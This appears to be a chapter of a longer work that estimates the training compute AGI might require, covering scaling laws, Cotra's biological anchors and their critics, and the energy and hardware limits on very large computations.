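A scaling law predicts the performance of a large model from the results of smaller ones. The usual form for language models is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the *loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data. To fit the formula, engineers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and choose the five constants that best reproduce the measured losses.

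In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted their loss to the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. They concluded that parameters and data should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart the DeepMind team had published and found that the original constants fitted it badly. Their own fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

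With these constants, the run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP has a predicted loss of 1.82 + 0.032 + 0.028 = 1.88. Ten times more compute, divided evenly between parameters and data, lowers the predicted loss to 1.86, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 15.3 to 15.6 per cent.

It is hard to tell from this what the larger model could do that the smaller one could not. Most tokens are easy to predict or a matter of chance, so a small change in average prediction error can hide a large change on the few tokens that depend on careful reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's success rate on mathematics problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The constants in the scaling laws apply to one type of network, trained in one way on one type of data, a point the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes in arguing that scaling laws do not limit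 AI in general.

For reinforcement learning, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues proposed a different curve in 2025, which predicts success rates directly:

R = R₀ + (Rₘₐₓ − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^b)

Here R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, Rₘₐₓ is the ceiling, C is the compute used, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20 per cent, its ceiling is 60 per cent and b is 1, it reaches 40 per cent when C = M, 56 per cent with ten times as much compute, and just under 60 per cent with a hundred times as much. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to test such curves, and predicted the result of a run of 100,000 chip-hours from its early part. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others mostly affected how fast the model approached it.

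If the curve is right, a learner cannot reach a target above its ceiling with any amount of compute, but a better method might reach it. The curve describes success on problems like those in training, so it does not provide an estimate of the compute needed for AGI.

### From loss to ability

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to relate a model's loss to its ability with a method they called the *Direct Approach*. They imagine an ideal judge who reads a text and decides whether a person or the model wrote it. If the judge cannot tell which over the length of a whole task, the model should be able to replace a person on that task.

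Each token of human text gives the judge, on average, L − E units of evidence against the model, which is 0.06 in the example. The judge needs ln 100, or 4.6 units, to reach odds of 100 to 1, so about 76 tokens, a short paragraph, are enough. For the model to stay undetected for 10,000 tokens, perhaps the length of a scientific paper, the gap L − E would have to fall to 0.00046. According to the fitted formula, the gap is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.178, so this takes about 7 × 10^11 times more compute, or roughly 10^38 FLOP in total.

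A human judge would need more text than an ideal one. If experts need ten times as much, the gap can be ten times larger, and the estimate falls by a factor of 400,000 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a debatable assumption about judges.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound, because a model can do a job well without writing exactly as people do. A more serious problem is that the value of E is uncertain. The two fits to Hoffmann's experiments give 1.69 and 1.82, a difference about twice the whole gap of 0.06. The approach also assumes that human writing contains the ability being learned, even though it leaves out many intermediate steps.

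### Starting from the brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the brain instead. She asked how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a single transformative AI (TAI) model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI is not quite the same as AGI, because a model could transform the economy without doing everything people can do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra thinks a collection of interacting systems is more likely than a single model, but uses the single model as a rough upper bound.

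Her main formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words. H is the *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of samples, each one horizon long. Cotra estimated K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 from existing models. In ordinary language-model training, each token is almost a separate sample.

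To estimate F, she used the work of her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One method counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal roughly once a second or less. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, matching the whole brain takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10^21.

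Cotra took 10^15 as her central estimate for the brain and assumed that a machine would need ten times more, so F = 10^16. Present networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she assumed that a model working at human speed would run between 0.1 and 10 times per second. From this she arrived at a central value of P = 3 × 10^14 parameters. The number of samples is then 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14. Only the horizon is left to choose:

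| Effective horizon | Training FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10^30 | 13,000 |
| 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 400,000 |
| 9 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 400 million |
| 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 400 billion |

Cotra used probability distributions rather than single values. Her medians are somewhat lower, at 10^31 for short horizons (up to 17 minutes), 3 × 10^34 for medium ones (up to about 12 days) and 10^38 for long ones (from about nine hours to 32 years).

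The exponent is also uncertain, though it matters less than the horizon. Hoffmann's result for language models corresponds to an exponent of 1 and about 20 samples per parameter, while Cotra's formula gives about two samples per parameter at this size. Using 20 would make every figure in the table about nine times larger. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* notes that even expert teams appear to have measured such exponents wrongly, and expresses scepticism about using horizon lengths for forecasts.

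### Why the horizon could be seconds or years

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would probably have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person, and gradient descent is less efficient than that. Engineers might therefore have to train a model to be a good learner, which is called *meta-learning*. Natural selection presumably made animals good learners, and it may have taken a whole generation to show which of two similar brains learned better. If meta-learning needs trials that long, each training sample would last months or years.

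Several things could shorten the horizon. A teacher can reward actions that usually lead to good results later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. And long-term behaviour may be simple enough to learn from few samples. If a model needs a million one-second samples to learn to walk and only 100 samples of 10,000 seconds to learn which way to go, the average sample is about two seconds long, even though the task has a horizon of almost three hours.

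Cotra gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. In a simple model Cotra proposes, a fraction q of the training goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills with the next-longest horizon, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes when q = 0.8 and more than four years when q = 0.2.

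Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman tested the idea in 2023 on simple reinforcement-learning tasks. They found that the number of samples needed is the sum of two parts, only one of which grows with the horizon. The formula, which multiplies everything by H, would therefore overestimate the compute for such tasks. However, their experiments did not cover tasks with rare rewards, which can need far more attempts, as the silent lock does.

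The formula can also estimate the compute needed for more modest abilities. Cotra considered a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. For a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per second and a horizon of one hour, the total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (Her report prints 10^11 as the parameter count in the calculation, but the stated result follows from 3 × 10^9.) At the price she assumed, that much computing would cost about $200 million, which could explain why nobody had trained such a model by 2020.

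Grok 4's training used about 25 times as much. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games suggests that this ability is now at least partly achievable. The result is evidence against the idea that such an ability must require vastly more compute than Cotra estimated, but it doesn't confirm her formula, because the model's training was nothing like the hour-long trials she imagined.

### The lifetime anchor

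Another approach counts the operations a brain performs while it learns, instead of using parameters and samples. Cotra assumed that a person takes 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that makes 10^24 FLOP. Using Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing speed, the total would be between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

Cotra expected engineers to need more compute than a human brain uses to learn. Her colleague Paul Christiano had found that human inventions tended to be 1,000 to 100,000 times more costly to make than their natural counterparts. Babies may also inherit useful knowledge, such as a sense of what faces look like. She therefore centred the estimate on 10^27 FLOP. She then reduced the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, since nobody had trained a transformative model with them, and this raised the median to 10^28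 FLOP. She gave the lifetime anchor a 5 per cent chance of being about right.

A related estimate starts from the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 million bytes, so evolution searched over compact instructions for building brains, not over every possible setting of their synapses. If a model needed only about 750 million parameters, but with horizons of one to 32 years, the median estimate would be 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that engineers could quickly find such a compact design. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by the same reasoning the video-game learner would have needed only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and she thought somebody would already have built it.

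### What children and language models learn from

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. In 2023, Alex Warstadt and colleagues set up a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by about age 13. A training run on 2 × 10^13 tokens uses about 1.5 × 10^13 words, 150,000 times as many. The gap is similar in games. Cotra notes that professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 years' worth of play.

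The gap in computation is much smaller. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years. The model used 1.2 × 10^26, about 300 times as many. The child hears far fewer words than the model processes, but uses about 500 times more computation on each one. If the brain actually does 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP per second, the ratio of total computation becomes 30,000 or 3. Much of the brain's activity serves sight and movement instead of language, so the child would be learning language more efficiently than these figures suggest.

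Other kinds of experience may explain part of the gap in words between children and large language models. Yann LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a large language model is trained on. But children born blind also learn to speak, so sight cannot be essential. Inheritance probably matters more. The genome holds 750 million bytes, which is far too little to store the strengths of 10^14 synapses but plenty for a good learning procedure.

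If engineers found such a procedure, the number of samples in Cotra's formula would be far smaller and the lifetime anchor would become a realistic guide. The compute used to search for the procedure would have to be counted separately.

### The evolution anchor

To account for that search, Cotra estimated how much computation took place in the brains of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that for most of that time the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any moment, so together they perform 10^25 FLOP per second. Today's seven or eight billion people add a similar amount, about 7 × 10^24, but there were far fewer people in the past. Multiplying 10^25 by 10^16 seconds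 gives 10^41 FLOP.

Engineers might need much less computation than evolution used. Most animals survived or died for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as disease or bad weather. Population sizes depended on the food supply, not on how many trials an efficient search would need. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made a similar point in their 2012 paper on evolutionary arguments and the difficulty of AI. Cotra adds that AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

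But 10^41 FLOP could also be much too low. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. If it evolves on only one in a million planets like Earth, repeating the process without knowing which planet would succeed would take about 10^47 FLOP on average, even though people on the successful planet would count only 10^41.

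How far evidence from Earth can settle whether intelligence evolves easily depends on a disputed question about probability. On one view, people should favour theories under which more observers like them exist, including theories on which intelligence evolves easily. On another, people's existence is no evidence either way if the universe is large enough to contain observers somewhere. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that depends less on this question. Octopuses and crows became good at solving problems independently of the human lineage, and people would exist even if they had not. This suggests that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals without extraordinary luck, though there is no such parallel for the last steps to human intelligence.

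Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, questions whether the estimate is an upper bound, because it counts only the computation done by brains. To repeat evolution on a computer, engineers would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in. One commenter on the post accepts that this extra computation is negligible for the other anchors, whose training environments resemble today's, but not for evolution. Storing text takes little computation compared with simulating an ocean. Engineers could use a simpler world, but nobody knows how simple it could be and still select for intelligence.

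### Whether the anchors mean anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and machines use resources so differently that a figure for one can't be used to estimate the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected new methods to make calculations based on current ones irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but many people could by 1920 because they had learned how.

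*Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute, reports that Yudkowsky put the right anchor for training compute somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can out of its experience. He expected new methods to move AI from the first towards the second, but the two are seventeen powers of ten apart.

Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's report while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that the method is meant to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. This is a reasonable defence of the upper anchors. Training one huge model is an unusually crude way to build AI, so if it would work with a given amount of compute, a better method should need less. New methods of the sort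 Yudkowsky expected would then mean the estimates are too high. But the defence assumes that the crude method would work, and the evolution anchor is a firm limit only if the evolution of intelligence on Earth did not depend on exceptional luck.

*10 quick takes about AGI* suggests a different comparison with the brain, based on the share of neurons that people use for tasks AI already does about as well, such as recognising speech and images. If that share is 20 per cent, AGI should need about five times as much compute as current systems. This method avoids guessing how many operations a neuron performs, but the 20 per cent was only an illustration. The post also assumes that the remaining abilities take about as much compute per neuron as the ones AI already has, which may well have been the easiest. Training GPT-4, the leading model when the post appeared in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25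 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Training Grok 4 took roughly 25 times as much but did not produce an AGI.

Cotra's forecast put transformative AI at around 2050. In 2025 John Crox compared an updated version of her model with data on what had happened since 2020. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the main error was that Cotra had greatly underestimated how fast training methods would improve, rather than her choice of anchors. With the corrected rates, the updated model predicts AGI in 2030. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the one he finds most plausible, a model like the brain with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the forecast.

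This agreement is weak support for the anchors. A forecast of 2030 has not yet come true, so it cannot confirm them. When compute and efficiency together grow about tenfold a year, a 1,000-fold error in the compute required moves the date by only about three years, so a forecast can be nearly right about the date even if its compute estimate is badly wrong.

Alexander also argues that METR's measurements rule out the short-horizon anchor, because models already complete tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. But METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of each training sample. Language models acquired most of their abilities by predicting one token at a time, and they can now do tasks that take people many hours. If anything, this supports the idea that short-horizon training can produce long-horizon skills.

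### Anchors that training runs have already passed

PaLM passed the unadjusted lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and Grok 4 exceeded it about 500 times over. For Cotra's adjusted medians, the comparison is as follows:

| Anchor | Cotra's probability | Median FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 20 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 20,000 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 6 million |
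| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 200 billion |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 200 trillion |

Cotra assigns the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. All of these figures assume the methods of 2020. If methods became three times more efficient each year, the rate Alexander takes from Epoch AI, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That also exceeds the adjusted lifetime median, but is still about 80 times below the short-horizon median.

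So a human lifetime's worth of computation is not enough to produce AGI with present methods. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor but does not refute it, because Cotra's distribution for that anchor has a long tail above the median. It also fits her view that children start with a much better learning procedure than gradient descent. By her rule, every large training run that fails to produce a transformative model should move some probability from the amounts of compute already tried to higher ones. But no run has used close to the amounts implied by the anchors she considered most likely, so the absence of AGI so far is hardly evidence against them.

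The anchors are directly relevant to the premise that no hardware could supply enough computation. Even the evolution anchor is only about 2^136 operations, compared with 2^1000 for a blind search over programs of 1,000 bits. However, the horizon-based anchors assume that the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to model size, as it has for language models. If learning some essential human ability were more like finding a large secret parity, that assumption would fail and the estimates would be far too low. The evolution anchor does not depend on this assumption, because it counts the operations in a search that is known to have succeeded at least once.

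## How much better hardware would have to be

How much a faster computer helps depends on how quickly a method's running time grows with the size of its input. If a method takes n^3 steps on an input of n bits, a million times more computing power lets it handle inputs 100 times larger. If it takes 2^n steps, the same gain adds only 20 bits to the input, because 2^20 is about a million. An exhaustive search limited to 89-bit programs could then cover 109-bit programs.

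Steady growth in computing power does not change this. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate would let an exhaustive search cover only 2.3 more bits each year.

### The largest possible computer

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. He used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, who proved that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. Lloyd took E to be the energy of all matter close enough for its light to have reached us, at a density of about 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre, and counted operations over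 roughly 10^10 years.

Since 10^120 is about 2^399, exhaustive search can cover programs of up to about 400 bits, or 50 characters of text, even if testing each candidate takes only one operation. In Lloyd's formula, the number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times older would extend this limit by fewer than seven bits. If learning requires trying every program of 1,000 bits, as AIXItl and Levin search do, then the hardware premise is true.

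By the same theorem, one kilogram of matter could perform up to 5 × 10^50 elementary operations per second if all its mass counts as energy. Even if each FLOP took a thousand of these operations, the kilogram could do 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate for evolution, in less than a microsecond. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but because it is theoretically possible, the obstacles to a computation of 10^41 FLOP are energy, money and engineering.

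### A finite target in years and in joules

A training run of 10^41 FLOP would be 2 × 10^14 times as large as Grok 4's. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, companies would reach that size in about 20 years. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which would mean 18 to 24 years.

The energy required makes this date hard to believe. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP takes 7 × 10^28 joules. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the world's energy use at just over 20 terawatts, or about 6 × 10^20 joules a year. The computation would use as much energy as the world does in 110 million years.

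The result is almost the same with newer equipment. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. It has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and the largest centres draw nearly a gigawatt. That comes to about 1.5 × 10^12 operations per joule for the whole site, including cooling and networking. At that efficiency, the computation would use as much energy as the world does in a little over 100 million years. Colossus 2 would need two trillion years to finish it, even if its chips always ran at full speed.

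Cotra's other estimates are much lower. The last column of the table assumes the highest efficiency that Ho and colleagues expect conventional chips to reach, 207 times that of the H100.

| Cotra's anchor | Training FLOP | Years at fivefold growth | World energy use, H100 | World energy use, estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2 | 6 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 6 | 4 days | 29 minutes |
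| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 11 | 34 years | 2 months |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 16 | 110,000 years | 550 years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 20 | 110 million years | 550,000 years |

At the estimated limit, a run of 10^31 FLOP would need about one gigawatt for a year, roughly as much power as the largest data centres draw now. A run of 10^41 FLOP would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth for about a century.

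The anchors look close together in the column of years because those years are based on money, chips and power continuing to grow as they have so far. Spending on each training run has grown 3.5-fold a year. If that continued for 20 years, a run that costs $100 million now would cost about 7.6 × 10^18 dollars, roughly 38,000 times what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the whole world economy to produce in 2042. The trend will therefore end long before it reaches 10^41 FLOP, but the growth rate alone is not enough to predict when.

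### Where the growth comes from

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying this factor of 1.49 by the 3.5-fold annual growth in spending gives 5.2, which matches the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

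Computing performance per dollar improves in jumps. It rose only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, and then the average roughly doubled as companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but does roughly 200 times as much work, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation.

Companies have also trained for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of the largest training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a company planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. The largest runs should reach that length in about 2027.

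Power use has grown more slowly than compute because chips have become more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train leading models was doubling every year as of 2025, while efficiency improved by about 40 per cent a year. Together with longer training runs, these rates account for growth in training compute of about 3.9-fold a year, slightly below the estimated range. The estimates cover different periods, so they need not match exactly. Even annual doubling of power cannot continue for long. A one-gigawatt data centre that doubled its power use every year would, after about 14 years, use as much energy as the whole world does now.

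### How far current growth could go by 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and 20 times the median for Cotra's lifetime anchor. According to the report, power would be the first constraint and chip production the second.

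Developments since then make this look plausible. Colossus 2 could complete a run of about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. Fourteen such centres working together could reach 2 × 10^29. They would draw about 14 gigawatts with today's equipment, or about 5 if efficiency kept improving at its present rate until 2030. The power capacity of the largest data centre has been doubling every ten months. If that continued, a single site could reach 5 gigawatts in about two years.

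Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, also concluded that growth in investment, data, hardware and energy could continue to the end of the decade. It listed a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or power as the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

Other work by the institute suggests why growth may slow anyway. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than this only if they get longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. Leading companies can still increase their share, but Epoch AI expects them to hold much more of the total within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would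 take dramatic changes in the economy.

Large data centres also take longer to build than small ones. According to Epoch AI, xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical and the largest sites can take several years. Some have arrived sooner than expected. In the same analysis, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but according to the November 2026 figures, it will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

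The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that natural text will run out at about the same time. Progress comparable to that of the first six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. The post says that AGI could be decades away if reinforcement learning mostly brings out what base models can already do. The studies of RLVR still disagree on whether it does.

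Beyond 2030, communication between chips also becomes a limit. Each step of training needs the result of the one before. Adding chips reduces how much each must calculate per step, but not the time their messages take. Epoch AI estimated that with 2024 hardware these delays would cap a training run at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. Companies could raise the cap with faster connections or by processing more data in each step. A simulation of evolution would be less affected, because simulated animals can live and learn separately, as in Raj's calculation with a billion agents.

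### The energy limit of conventional chips

In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. If every FLOP erased only one bit, 10^41 FLOP would take less energy than the world uses in half a year.

An H100 spends about 7 × 10^−13 joules on each 16-bit operation, around 250 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. Ho and colleagues estimated how much of this difference engineers could remove while still using conventional digital chips. Random heat would constantly flip a bit stored with the minimum energy, so they assume each transistor switch needs roughly 10 to 350 times more. They also assume that the simplest useful operation, on 4-bit numbers, switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors.

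Wires may use even more energy than transistors. Every signal must charge a wire, and the energy this takes is proportional to the wire's length, its capacitance per centimetre and the square of the voltage. Shrinking the components shortens the wires, but the capacitance per centimetre barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut this energy by a factor of 49, but at such low voltages it becomes difficult to tell whether a transistor is on or off.

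Combining these estimates, Ho and colleagues arrived at 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. The energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit numbers, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation either way giving a range of about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, chips would achieve the full 207-fold improvement in about 16 years, by the late 2030s.

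At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain gets about 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, which is 36 times as many as an H100 but only about a sixth of the estimated limit for chips. So if his estimate is right, conventional chips could become more efficient than the brain.

### Reversible, analogue and quantum computers

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information. A *reversible* computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it could use less energy than this minimum. Its circuits would charge and discharge their wires slowly and recover most of the energy. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible computers because they would require a substantial redesign of today's chips. Reversible computers would also run more slowly, so doing the same work in the same time would take more of them.

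*Analogue* computers represent numbers as physical quantities such as voltages, so a few components can do a multiplication that takes hundreds of transistors on a digital chip. Some designs do the arithmetic in the memory that holds the numbers, which saves the energy of moving them. The main difficulty is noise, which limits precision, although neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic better than most programs do. It is uncertain how much energy analogue machines would save in a large training run.

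Reversible and analogue machines could make a large finite target feasible, but they reduce only the resources needed for each operation. Even a million-fold saving would let an exhaustive search cover only about 20 more bits.

Quantum computers can slow the growth in the number of steps. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that finds the one correct candidate among N with about 0.8 × √N checks. A search over 2^n candidates then takes about 2^(n/2) checks, which doubles the number of bits that a given budget can cover. If each quantum operation used the same resources as an ordinary one, the Grok 4 budget would cover 178 bits instead of 89, and all the matter in the universe would cover about 800 instead of 400. Searching all programs of 1,000 bits would still take about 10^150 checks. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum method can do substantially better when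 each check reveals only whether a candidate is right.

The practical gain would be smaller, because quantum operations are much slower than ordinary ones and need elaborate error correction. Grover's steps also have to run one after another, so dividing a search among 100 quantum computers makes it only ten times faster.

Quantum computers have much larger advantages on some problems with special structure. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time, so Kearns and Valiant's hardness results based on RSA would not apply to a learner with a large quantum computer. But nobody has found a comparable algorithm for AES, parity with errors, or NP-hard problems in general.

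None of these machines is likely to arrive soon at the scale AI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that six major improvements to the transistor each took between 12 and 40 years to get from prototype to mass production. They gave a 0.3 per cent chance that AGI would run on a technology other than the transistor by 2043.

### Better methods instead of better hardware

Engineers can also close the gap by reducing the operations that learning takes. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how fast this is happening. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the improvement was about 4-fold a year. In the same year, Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3-fold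 from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

These figures are less consistent than they seem because they don't all measure the same thing. Prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall even if training takes just as much computation. For example, a company can train a small model on more data until it matches a larger one. The small model then takes less computation to run, but may have taken more to train.

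A direct comparison gives a much lower figure. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looks at GPT-2 XL, a language model that cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019. Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024, about 64 to 74 times less. Hardware prices account for a factor of about 10, and the new run used about a third as many FLOP. The remaining factor of two or so would come from using the hardware more efficiently.

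Using a third as many FLOP after five years is an improvement of about 1.25-fold a year. An improvement of threefold a year would have reduced the FLOP 240-fold. The gain was smaller partly because Karpathy was reproducing an old model, not looking for the least computation that would match its abilities. Gains may also be greater for larger models. The Direct Approach's estimate was about 7 × 10^11 times more compute because the exponent in the scaling law is only 0.178. If a new method raised the exponent to 0.25, the same improvement would take about 3 × 10^8 times more compute. That reduction of more than 2,000-fold would hardly show in a test on small models.

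Forecasts depend heavily on how fast methods are assumed to improve. Suppose that training runs never exceeded Grok 4's compute and that AGI would take 10^31 FLOP with the methods of 2020, as in Cotra's short-horizon anchor. If better methods have cut the compute required by a factor of three each year since then and continue to do so, a training run of Grok 4's size would be enough about four years after Grok 4. With a factor of 1.25 a year, it would take about 40 years.

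Neither rate is very informative about the evolution anchor, which counts the operations of natural selection rather than those of any method engineers use. If an exhaustive search improved threefold a year, the search space it could cover would grow by only 1.6 bits a year. A much bigger improvement would require replacing the search with another method, which would refute the no-shortcut premise whatever happened to hardware.

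### A 2023 forecast that relied on hardware

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent. They defined transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work for at most $25 an hour, which is a higher standard than AGI. They multiplied ten probabilities, two of which concern hardware: a 16 per cent chance that running an AGI becomes cheap enough, and a 46 per cent chance that the world builds enough chips and power plants. Without those two, the result would have been about 5 per cent.

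They were pessimistic about running costs because they estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They cited a study in which it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce one neuron, and they argued that neurons also compute when they are not firing. On their estimate, matching the brain with H100s would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Costs would therefore have to fall by a factor of about 100,000, and they expected better hardware to reduce them by a factor of only 10 to 100 by about 2038.

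The upper end of that range is hard to reconcile with the brain's power use. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 10^21 FLOP per second could erase fewer than seven bits per FLOP, even at Landauer's minimum energy per bit, while a digital multiplier erases far more. The estimate may still be right for a digital computer that imitates every detail of a neuron, but an AGI may not have to do that.

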